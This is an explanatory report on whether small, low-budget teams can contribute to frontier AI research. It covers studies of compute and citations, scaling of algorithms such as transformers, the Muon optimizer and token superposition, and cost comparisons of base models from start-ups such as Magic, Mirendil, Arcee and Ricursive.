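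Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at three leading language-processing conferences. They measured computing power by taking the largest set of GPUs each paper mentioned and multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed. Only 38.5% of papers gave enough information for this. They analyzed citations only for papers from 2020 to 2023, since later ones had had little time to collect any.

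In each of those years, the 20% of papers with the most computing power had 84% to 90% of the total but received only 27% to 32% of the citations. That is still more than the 20% expected if computing power made no difference. About 14.5% of these papers were among the most-cited 10%, compared with 9.1% of the rest.

Chen and colleagues then adjusted for factors such as topic, year, conference and team size. Ten times as much computing power was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher among papers on the same topic from the same year (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8). Computing power explained only an additional 0.4% of the variation in rank. Under a different ranking method, the difference was 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

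Hao's group emphasizes that compute and citations are correlated, while Chen's emphasizes that compute explains little. Both can be true, because a real correlation may still predict little about any particular paper. Hao's group also compared institutions, and those with many fast chips tend to have famous researchers and good connections too. Chen's group compared individual papers and adjusted for several such differences.

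The result also depends on whether citations are measured by count or by rank. In Hao and colleagues' data, the average paper had 40 citations and the median only 8, because a few very popular papers raise the average well above the median. When Chen and colleagues analyzed the number of citations instead of the rank, ten times the computing power was associated with 61% more citations. More compute may increase the chance of a big success more than it helps the typical paper.

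Hao and colleagues found that citations were more closely related to total computing speed than to the number of GPUs, which suggests that better chips matter. But Chen and colleagues found that the number of GPUs was a more consistent predictor than having newer chips. This difference between the studies is harder to explain.

Neither group can show that compute causes citations, because authors with a strong idea may also find it easier to get GPUs. Both groups also miss much of the compute used in research on how models behave, because a company like OpenAI often owns the hardware, as it did for Betley's team.

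Citations are also poor evidence of adoption. Researchers cite papers to credit data, compare results or disagree, and a company that uses a method in a closed model may never say so. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) measured companies' citations and adoption separately. Google and Microsoft had the most citations from 2010 to 2023. To measure adoption, the paper counted how often each company's innovations appeared in the ten largest language models with public documentation. Google's appeared most often and OpenAI's about a third as often, followed by Meta's and DeepMind's; Microsoft's were not in the top four.

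Google's lead may come partly from using its own methods in its models, such as PaLM, one of the most capable models of 2022. But PaLM also used rotary embedding, which Google adopted from Su's much smaller company.

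## Whether results from small models hold for large ones

Many of the methods on Barnett's list came from experiments that would cost less than $1,000 today. But if a small team wants its method used in the best models, the method may have to work in a frontier run with 100,000 times as much compute as the team's largest test. A method that helps in the test may do nothing at that scale, and one that looks useless in the test may matter a great deal.

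### Shifting a curve and steepening it

The part of a model's loss that scale can remove shrinks as compute grows, roughly as

L − E = A × C^−α

where L is the loss, E the part that scale can't remove, and C the compute. Some methods double efficiency at every scale, which amounts to replacing C with 2C. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the line moves sideways and keeps its slope. A scale-dependent innovation can instead make the line steeper, raising the exponent from α to some larger number β. The gap between the old and new lines then widens as compute grows, and the compute efficiency gain is proportional to C^(1 − α/β), where C is what the old method would have needed.

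If the old exponent is 0.07 and the new one is 0.10, the gain is proportional to C^0.3, so it doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The table compares this made-up method, which breaks even at 10¹⁹ FLOP, with one that doubles efficiency at every scale. Prices are based on the rate Vergnes paid.

| Compute needed by the old method, FLOP | Price | Gain if the curve shifts | Gain if the curve steepens |
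|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | $0.66 | 2× | 0.5× |
| 10¹⁹ | $6.60 | 2× | 1× |
| 10²⁰ | $66 | 2× | 2× |
| 10²² | $6,600 | 2× | 8× |
| 10²⁶ | $66 million | 2× | 128× |

A team that tested only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would reject the method that is worth 64 times more at the frontier. If it spent about $73 more on tests at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰, it would see gains of 0.5, 1 and 2, and might guess that the gain would keep doubling. Researchers who agree that scale matters can therefore still disagree about whether a small team can do frontier research.

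### From LSTMs to transformers

The best evidence that slopes differ comes from a comparison of transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team, mostly at MIT, couldn't find most of that gain in small models. Most of the improvements they tested gave less than 2× individually. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× expected from multiplying the separate gains.

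The team then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. The removable loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. On those figures, every tenfold increase in an LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. A transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, and one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ was 29 times as efficient. (An earlier version of the paper put these gains at 6.3 and 26.)

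Newer changes to the transformer affected the slope much less. The team built a "Retro Transformer" without four of them, including rotary embedding and RMSNorm, and its exponent was 0.089. Rotary embedding and RMSNorm are two of the clearest cases of outsiders' methods reaching leading models, so this suggests that those outsiders contributed a modest gain that applies at any model size.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360× from better algorithms. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain is only about 20×, so someone who trained only tiny models would have gained more from better chips, since the paper attributes 32× to a decade of Moore's law.

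The total is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 6,930× in the version they presented at the ICML conference in 2026. A 25% error in either direction in the difference between the two exponents would change that figure to as little as 485× or as much as 35,860×, even with the curves fixed to match the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI, discussing the earlier version, pointed out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP while the extrapolation ran to 10²³, and said the slopes might change over that range. The revised version still extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

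### Would a small test have missed it?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large labs have gained more from new algorithms than small developers have, and that a transformative method may look modest until somebody spends a lot on it. Josephson (2025) had made a stronger claim in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, writing that the largest advances "couldn't just be scaled up from smaller versions" and took large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

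Josephson was summarizing *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a 2025 University of Chicago paper by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues. They sorted well-known methods into those that help at any scale and those that mainly help at large scale. They put the transformer in the second group, along with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and two more efficient forms of attention. They then added several of the methods to small versions of GPT-2 and measured the gain in compute efficiency.

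| Change | The study's label | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalization | Compute-independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embedding | Compute-independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization, rotary embedding and FlashAttention together | Compute-independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

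The two attention methods improved with size, consistent with their labels, but neither reached break-even, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The "compute-independent" gains shrank, and the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Every run stopped after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the full-size model needs, so some of these differences may be due to incomplete training.

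The history is stronger evidence against Josephson's claim. By the study's own figures, the smaller of the original transformers used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and translated at least as well as the best earlier system, which used more than 20 times as much. That run would cost about $2 at Vergnes's price. A critic replied online that the inventors of the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention had each needed only around 10¹⁹ FLOP, and that a small experiment can show a method is promising even if the method doesn't work equally well at both scales.

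Multi-query attention illustrates the critic's point, because it saves memory when a model generates text, a benefit that training loss doesn't measure. In the original 2019 experiments, which used a small model, it cut generation time from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token. Researchers could have predicted from the memory savings that larger models would benefit too.

The critic conceded that the unpublished methods large labs use now may be harder to predict from small tests. Famous breakthroughs are also a biased sample, since a method with a huge effect is easy to notice in a small test and most methods have smaller effects.

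Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that compute helps with discovery even when it isn't strictly necessary. When a method's advantage grows with scale, even a clumsy version wins at large enough scale. If nobody had discovered the transformer, a badly built one today might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM and a good one 1,000 times, and either advantage would be obvious. At small scale, the same mistakes could hide the advantage completely. A small team therefore needs more skill than a large lab to recognize that the same idea works.

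Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning depends on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reward success. GRPO has this limit. But Forethought says there's no conclusive evidence, and nobody has measured a slope for reinforcement learning as Gundlach's team did for pretraining.

That team's own experiments are strong evidence that careful small tests can reveal a steeper slope. The final set took three days on eight V100s, GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2017. The researchers knew in advance that transformers had won, which made it much easier to decide what to test, but the difference in slope was measurable in models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

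### The NanoGPT speedrun

Entrants in a public contest have tested hundreds of ideas at about this scale. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy published code that trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes on eight H100s. Keller Jordan, a researcher, then turned this into a race called the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants use eight H100s to train a model to a loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and the shortest time wins. The target is the loss of Karpathy's model, according to a copy of the rules on Ecosyste.ms.

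By January 2025 the NanoGPT speedrun record was three minutes, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how it fell later that year to two minutes and 20 seconds. In May 2026 three Yale students lowered it to 81.2 seconds during a class project. They report in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) that dozens of experiments failed before they found a change to the attention layers that let them cut 30 training steps, which saved 0.6 seconds. At $24 an hour for the machine, a record run now costs about 54 cents, so almost anyone can afford dozens of failed runs. AI agents compete too, though Prime Intellect found that they still needed human records to build on.

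The speedrun contest rewards whatever is fastest for one model size on one machine, including tricks that only suit very short runs. Magic, which trains much larger models, values speedruns for their quick feedback but says that "many things that improve tiny models don't improve big models." It also found that it could remove some features present in most language models without hurting performance at scale. At least one speedrun record has carried over to larger models, but Magic doesn't list the methods that failed, so outsiders can't tell what fraction would.

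### How Muon works

Jordan and six collaborators published the Muon optimizer in a 2024 blog post. According to its page on PyPI, a site that distributes software, Muon improved the speedrun record by a factor of 1.35.

Most language models have used AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately, according to how large its recent gradients have been. (A gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in a parameter.) Muon works on whole matrices of parameters. It first averages the recent gradients for a matrix into another matrix, M. Any matrix can be split into separate directions with different strengths:

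M = U Σ Vᵀ

U and V hold the directions, and Σ holds their strengths, called singular values. Muon discards the strengths and updates the parameters using U Vᵀ. If M has one direction of strength 10 and another of strength 0.1, an ordinary update would barely move along the weaker one. Muon moves equally far along both, so the model also learns from patterns that produce only weak gradients.

Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result by repeatedly multiplying matrices, which GPUs do very fast. A simplified version replaces each strength s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, so every strength moves toward 1 without the program having to separate the directions. Muon uses a faster formula and repeats it five times. According to its GitHub page, a model learns over 30% more from the same data, for less than 3% extra running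 time.

### Who adopted it, and what they had to change

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used Muon at large scale. *AdaMuon* (2025) describes two problems with Muon at that scale. The parameters could grow too large for the 16-bit number format used in training. Developers also had to tune two learning rates (the settings that control how far each step moves the parameters), because Muon handles only matrices and leaves other parameters to Adam.

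Moonshot's fix was a small change to the update for a matrix W with m rows and n columns:

new W = W − η × (0.2 × √max(m, n) × U Vᵀ + λ × W)

Here η is the learning rate. The last term, called weight decay, shrinks the parameters slightly at every step so they can't keep growing. The square root compensates for the shape of the matrix. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a typical entry of U Vᵀ is 1/64. Multiplying by 0.2 × 64 brings it to 0.2, about the size of a typical AdamW update, so both optimizers can share a learning rate.

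Moonshot tested this on Moonlight, a model that uses about 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters at a time. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that Moonlight trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, which took about 10²³ FLOP, or $68,000 at Vergnes's price. A well-funded small team could have paid for the run even at several times that price. Moonshot then used a further variant for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss, and that DeepSeek-V4 also adopted Muon. DeepSeek kept Moonshot's rule but changed 0.2 to 0.18, according to *MeqMuon* (2026). PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, now includes both Jordan's version and Moonshot's.

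The larger DeepSeek-V4 model took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Magic's count, millions of times as much as a speedrun entry. Muon is therefore good evidence that a small group can invent a method that the leading open-weight models adopt, though it is weaker evidence about closed models. It also fits the moderate view of what small teams can do, because a better-funded company tested it at scale. Jianlin Su, the inventor of rotary embedding, was one of the people who argued for Muon inside Moonshot.

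### How much of the advantage survives

Labs' adoption of the Muon optimizer doesn't show how much it helps a large model, because a lab is unlikely to train a trillion-parameter model twice just to compare optimizers. Comparisons in smaller models have given conflicting results.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested AdamW against ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They suspected that inventors had been comparing well-tuned new optimizers with badly tuned old ones. In one widely copied setup, changing only AdamW's learning rate made it twice as fast. With every optimizer carefully tuned, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the best ones, including Muon, were only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon's average score on ten standard tests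 was no better than AdamW's. From a curve fitted to their results, they predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

A gain of 1.1× would still save about $30 million on a run the size of Grok 4's, at Vergnes's price. A prediction that the gain disappears is more worrying for anyone who relies on small tests. But other groups got different answers:

| Source of the estimate | Parameters | Muon's speed relative to AdamW |
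|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 400 million to 1.5 billion | 2× |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* | 100 million to 4 billion | 1.1× to 1.2× |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 130 million to 1.2 billion | Up to 1.4×, falling to 1.1× |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | About 1.4× throughout |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026, with a modified Muon | 1.2 billion | 1.2× to 1.3× |

*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reported that Muon needed 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW. Qiu, Chen and colleagues at New York University argued in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) that Muon's gain shrinks when researchers don't adjust their training settings correctly for larger models. Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW when they used their own rules for adjusting the settings, but its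 advantage quickly disappeared with the usual settings.

Small tuning errors matter this much because loss falls slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to compute^−0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to roughly a 40% difference in compute. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore produce an apparent speed-up or hide a real one.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the 2025 study, attributes the shrinking gain to weight decay. Weight decay controls how large the parameters are, and therefore how much a step of a given length changes their direction. The team's fix, Hyperball, holds the size of each matrix constant, so the learning rate directly sets the change of direction. This restored a gain of 20% to 30% at 1.2 billion parameters. In a pair of 8-billion-parameter runs, Muon with Hyperball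 finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the team had chosen the settings for both by hand. The 2025 curve predicted no advantage for ordinary Muon at that size, so the result is encouraging.

*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found the familiar problem of an undertuned baseline in another attempt to fix Muon's weight decay. In small models, about 90% of the reported gain disappeared once the researchers tuned the ordinary version equally well. The remaining gain was real and grew from about 10% to 21% of the original gain as the number of active parameters rose eightfold. Someone who tested only the smallest model might have dismissed it as noise.

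Pretraining loss may also be the wrong thing to compare. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than models trained with Muon, even though Muon is usually ahead before fine-tuning. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon with less data per parameter. Most people use models that have been through post-training, so a small team that measures only pretraining loss could pick the wrong optimizer.

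### Making small tests more predictive

The rules that Qiu and colleagues used build on maximal update parameterization, or μP. It sets the learning rate so that each training step changes a layer's output by about the same amount, however wide the layer is. AdamW changes each parameter by a similar amount at any width, and a wider layer adds up more of these changes, so its output changes more. The learning rate should therefore be inversely proportional to the width. If 0.008 works best at a width of 256, a layer 16 times as wide needs 0.0005. Muon limits the size of the whole update, so for a square matrix its learning rate can stay the same as the width grows.

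A team can then tune a small model thoroughly and reuse the settings in a large one that it could afford to train only once. But Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate still changed with model size for some optimizers and needed extra corrections. They also think Moonshot's way of matching AdamW's update size is incorrect, although it worked well enough for Kimi K2.

Wen and colleagues' 2025 study found the best settings at 12 combinations of model size and amount of data, fitted a curve to each setting, and used the curves to choose settings for larger models. For AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search.

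With good settings, it is reasonable to fit a scaling law to a series of small runs, but even a large lab can get this wrong. In 2020 a group at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that both should grow about threefold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the 2020 advice would waste almost three-quarters of the compute in a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but would make little difference at 10²⁰. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of OpenAI's models. They also traced it to leaving some parameters out of the count and using a fixed-length warm-up, both of which a careful small team could have avoided.

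Magic tests each change on three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps it if a curve fitted to the results suggests it will help at scale. Every few weeks it tries the accumulated changes at a tenth of its full scale, and every few months it does a full run. For a small team, a similar set of runs at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP would cost about $740 at Vergnes's price, or $1,300 to $6,200 at the prices Denain and Wu assume. If only one idea in fifty works, finding it would cost about $37,000 to $310,000, which is beyond most academics but well within the budget of a funded start-up.

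A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is 100,000 times larger than the biggest of those tests, so the team would be extrapolating about as far as Gundlach's team did. It might also miss problems that appear only at larger scale, like the extreme values that Dettmers and colleagues saw spread at around 6.7 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter would cost about another $3,600 at Vergnes's price, which is worth paying for an idea that has passed the cheaper tests.

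### Token superposition

Nous Research, a small lab that develops open models, offers a recent example of how far such evidence can go. Its *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* (2026) describes a method for the early part of training. The program averages the lists of numbers that represent a group of neighboring tokens and feeds the model the average. The model then predicts which tokens the next group contains, ignoring their order. With groups of six, it covers six times as much text for about the same amount of calculation.

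A model trained only this way would produce nonsense, because it would never learn word order within a group. So after the first 20% to 40% of training, the program switches back to ordinary tokens. The loss jumps at the switch and recovers within a few thousand steps. The finished model has the same design as an ordinary one, so it is no slower or more expensive to use.

Nous tested the idea at four sizes. Its largest model has 10 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion for each token.

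| Parameters | Training method | Tokens of text | Hours on a B200 GPU | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | Ordinary | 42 billion | 34 | 3.212 |
| 270 million | Superposition | 105 billion | 34 | 3.142 |
| 600 million | Ordinary | 42 billion | 61 | 3.019 |
| 600 million | Superposition | 105 billion | 61 | 2.943 |
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 75 billion | 443 | 2.677 |
| 3 billion | Superposition | 105 billion | 247 | 2.676 |
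| 10 billion | Ordinary | 1.05 trillion | 12,311 | 2.252 |
| 10 billion | Superposition | 2 trillion | 4,768 | 2.236 |

At 3 billion parameters, superposition reached the same loss 1.8 times as fast. At 10 billion, it was 2.6 times as fast, ended with a slightly lower loss, and scored better on all four standard tests. If a B200 costs $3.50 to $6.25 an hour, the price implied by CloverLM's bill for similar chips, the two largest runs together would have cost $60,000 to $107,000.

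This is much better evidence than a speedrun record, and the gain seems to grow with scale. But the two largest comparisons also differ in the kind of model, the length of training and the size of the token groups, so they don't establish how the gain changes with scale. The best group size also rose with model size, from somewhere between three and eight at 270 million parameters to perhaps 16 at 10 billion, where Nous tried only one group size. Nous says it has too few data points to fit a scaling law.

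The comparison also has the weakness that Wen and colleagues warned about. Nous searched for the best learning rate at the two smaller sizes but used recommended values at the two larger ones, so a better-tuned ordinary run might close some of the gap. Nous also used AdamW throughout. Gains from different improvements often overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined them, so a lab that already uses Muon might gain less. Somebody entered a similar idea in the NanoGPT speedrun around the same time, which is some independent evidence that it works, at least in a very small model.

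Superposition also uses up text faster. A 3-billion-parameter model trained normally on 105 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.640, lower than with superposition on the same amount of text, although normal training took two and a half times as long. In the largest test, superposition needed about twice as much text as normal training. At that ratio, a developer working on the scale of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 would need about 60 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion.

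## Base models trained by small teams

Besides testing methods, several small companies have trained complete models from scratch. Their results help show whether small teams can do frontier research in the first sense, training a model that matches the best.

The $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for training DeepSeek-V3, often cited as evidence that training a base model is cheap, covers only one final run from pretraining to post-training. DeepSeek calculated it in its December 2024 technical report from 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek warned in the report, earlier research and experiments. When the reasoning model R1 came out a month later, many people mistook the $5.6 million for R1's entire cost. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's own training at about $294,000, but that run started from the finished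 V3 base model.

If V3's final run used 10% to 23% of its research compute, as Denain and Wu found at other developers, that compute cost $24 million to $56 million in total, which is still cheap by the standards of large labs. But DeepSeek had a cluster of 2,048 H800s for the run and a large research staff, so V3 is a better example of an efficient company than of a small team.

### Magic's fifty-fold saving

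Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, tried to make up for its lack of chips with a more efficient training recipe. In September 2026, it compared two of its models with leading open-weight base models by measuring how well each predicted text that Magic had kept out of its own training data. The scores below are in bits per byte, so lower is better.

| Base model | Training compute, FLOP | Private code | Recent research papers | Worked solutions to math problems |
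|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, $0.5 million run | 1.6 × 10²³ | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic, $4 million run | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.695 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |

The cheaper model matched DeepSeek's on code, did slightly worse on papers and did better on math. The $4 million model beat all three rivals on every test.

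To turn these scores into a saving, Magic fitted a scaling law to its own runs and used it to calculate

saving = rival's compute / compute Magic's recipe needs to reach the rival's score

On private code, the curve reaches DeepSeek's 0.202 at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a compute saving of 48×. The saving depends heavily on the subject. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, it is 120× on computer science papers and 21× on math papers, and Magic deliberately gave less weight to subjects such as local news and sports. Magic's headline figure is a more cautious "over 10×", partly because newer models have also improved. Magic estimates that Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which would reduce Magic's saving on code from 31× over K2 to about 12× over K3.

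As in the Muon comparisons, a small change in a score makes a large difference to the saving. Between Magic's two runs, ten times the compute lowered the code score by only 4%. If the test gave Magic's model an unfair advantage of 2%, the true saving on code would be about 15×, and with a 5% advantage it would be less than 3×. To guard against this, Magic dropped any test document that shared a 96-character passage with its training data, and it extracted the test documents from their original files with different software from the one it used for pretraining. It also had Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, confirm the rivals' scores. Any leak of test material into the rivals' training data would have helped the rivals. Magic's model could still have had a subtler advantage, because Magic chose its training data to suit the subjects it cares about, and the code test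 included its own codebase.

The $0.5 million also excludes the cost of developing the recipe. Magic's three earlier full-scale models used 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, about 41 times as much as the $0.5 million run. At the $4 million run's price per operation, they would have cost about $16 million, not counting smaller tests. Early attempts "kept blowing up", and the team had to find bugs and stabilize training before it could look for savings. By Magic's measure, its efficiency then rose 11-fold between early 2026 and July, and another 24-fold by September.

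Magic credits its results to tens of changes to the model's design, the optimizer, the training objective and the data, but doesn't identify them. Nobody else can adopt them, so this work doesn't yet count as frontier research in the second sense, however good the methods are. Magic also couldn't compare its recipe with those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because their base models aren't available. Those companies may have found many of the same improvements.

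### Mirendil's single researcher

Mirendil, a San Francisco start-up, tried to use fewer people instead. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) reports that one researcher built Mirendil-Base, a model for code, in three and a half months. AI agents wrote more than 99% of the software and helped run experiments and find faults. The researcher chose which approaches to pursue and judged the results.

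Compute for the whole project, including research, small experiments and the final run, cost less than $10 million. According to 凤凰网's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), a Chinese news report, this figure also includes data processing and the tokens the agents used. It is therefore more complete than Magic's $0.5 million or DeepSeek's $5.6 million.

The researcher and agents started from an empty code repository and wrote the training system and data pipeline themselves, using general libraries such as PyTorch and popular open-source projects as examples. They trained the model on public code, web pages and datasets. Mirendil bought no data and used no synthetic text or distillation. 凤凰网 puts the model at between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters, a size that usually takes a specialized team.

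Mirendil tested the model on seven outside code repositories that appeared after its training, so it couldn't have memorized them.

| Model | Average bits per byte | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.193 | Post-trained |
| Mirendil-Base | 0.222 | Base |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.242 | Post-trained |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.243 | Base |
| Nemotron, 550 billion parameters | 0.247 | Base |

Post-training usually makes a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, as 凤凰网 points out, so the base versions of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would probably have scored better than the post-trained versions. The fairest comparisons are with the DeepSeek and Nvidia base models. Mirendil-Base beat both by about 10%, although it specializes in code and they don't.

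The gap to Kimi K3 is also probably larger than second place suggests. On its own code test, Magic needed about 145 times as much compute to improve from 0.222 to 0.194. Mirendil used different code and a different recipe, so this is only a loose guide, but a difference of 0.029 bits per byte can represent a lot of training. Kimi K3 is much bigger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running large models.

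Scores from the two companies' tests aren't comparable either. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.202 on Magic's code and 0.243 on Mirendil's, presumably because Mirendil's was harder to predict. Magic's 0.194 therefore doesn't show that its model is better than Mirendil-Base.

Mirendil's result is stronger evidence against the idea that pretraining needs a large staff than against the idea that it needs a lot of compute. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining would have cost $12 million to $54 million, so Mirendil spent less on compute, though not 50 times less. Larger models should show how far the approach extends. In another Chinese report, *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, 杨 (2026) says that in October Mirendil was 80% of the way through training a second, larger model and 19% of the way through a third. The third model will have between 2 trillion and 10 trillion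 parameters, and its score was already close to the second's. The $10 million doesn't cover either of these models.

### Arcee's and Ricursive's finished models

Arcee AI, which has about 30 staff, had little chance of a second try at training its largest model. *Tiny startup Arcee AI built a 400B open source LLM from scratch*, a TechCrunch report, says the company spent $20 million of the roughly $50 million it had raised to make all of its Trinity models in six months. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes this as going "all-in".

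The largest, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. That took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. If a B300 rents for $3.50 to $6.25 an hour, the cluster cost $170,000 to $310,000 a day.

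The first attempts were unstable. Trinity Large has many sets of parameters, called experts, and a part called the router sends each token to a few of them. If some experts get too many tokens and others too few, part of the model goes to waste. The usual remedy gives each expert a bias and moves it up or down by a fixed amount after every step, to attract more tokens or fewer. The team suspected that this was part of the trouble, because a fixed step always overshoots once the balance is nearly right. It switched to a rule that, in simplified form, is

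change in bias = λ × tanh(2 × (average load − expert's load) / average load)

where λ is a small constant and tanh is a function that stays close to its input for small values and levels off at 1. An expert that receives 1% too few tokens now gets a nudge of 0.02λ, while the old rule would have moved it by the full λ. The new rule also averages recent changes, to smooth out noise. The team made several other changes too, so the report doesn't show how much this one helped, but the final run finished without a single sudden jump in loss.

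Other decisions also show how little slack Arcee had. It fixed its tokenizer before its multilingual data was ready, so the tokenizer handles Chinese, Japanese and Korean less efficiently than DeepSeek's. Late in the training run, the team found a better way to mix documents within each batch and switched to it mid-run instead of saving it for the next model. The step-to-step variation in the loss then fell by a factor of 2.4, though the data changed at the same time.

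Arcee's 30 people also needed two other companies to produce this model in six months. Prime Intellect ran the GPU clusters, and several of its staff are among the report's authors. DatologyAI prepared all the pretraining data, which included more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Trinity Large beat Meta's Llama, according to the TechCrunch headline, but by 2026 the Llama models were no longer among the best open-weight models.

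Ricursive Intelligence, which builds AI for designing computer chips, gives the fullest account of costs in *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*. The company spent $32 million on all its research and development for Ripple, including failed experiments, synthetic data, post-training and the final runs. Ripple uses all of its 65 billion parameters for every token and trained on 12 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3 required.

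Ricursive started from the published recipe for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 and tested changes on a series of models with up to 4 billion parameters. A new design for passing information between layers helped in the smaller models but not at 4 billion parameters, so the team rejected it. An extra normalization step made no difference in the smaller models but helped at 4 billion. With the changes it kept, the team matched Olmo 3's performance on code using up to 16 times less compute. Most of the design changes came from other groups' published papers. Ricursive's contribution was finding a combination that worked, which is closer to the first sense of frontier research than to the second.

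Ricursive says Ripple cost a tenth as much as Beam, a model from the start-up Reflection that was previously the best American open-weight model for agentic coding. That comparison is very rough. Reflection had reportedly committed to paying $150 million a month for compute, and Beam took about two months to train. Ricursive seems to have estimated Beam's cost by multiplying these figures, but Reflection may have used some of that compute for other work.

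### From predicting text to doing tasks

Magic and Mirendil measured how well their models predict text, while most people want models that can complete tasks. The two abilities are related, but Magic's results show how much performance on them can differ. The company briefly trained its models with reinforcement learning and tested them on 400 private math competition problems.

| Model | Problems solved |
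|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% |
| Claude 5.1 | 98% |
| Kimi K3 | 75% |
| Magic, $4 million run plus reinforcement learning | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| Magic, $0.5 million run plus reinforcement learning | 31% |
| Nemotron 3 | 27% |

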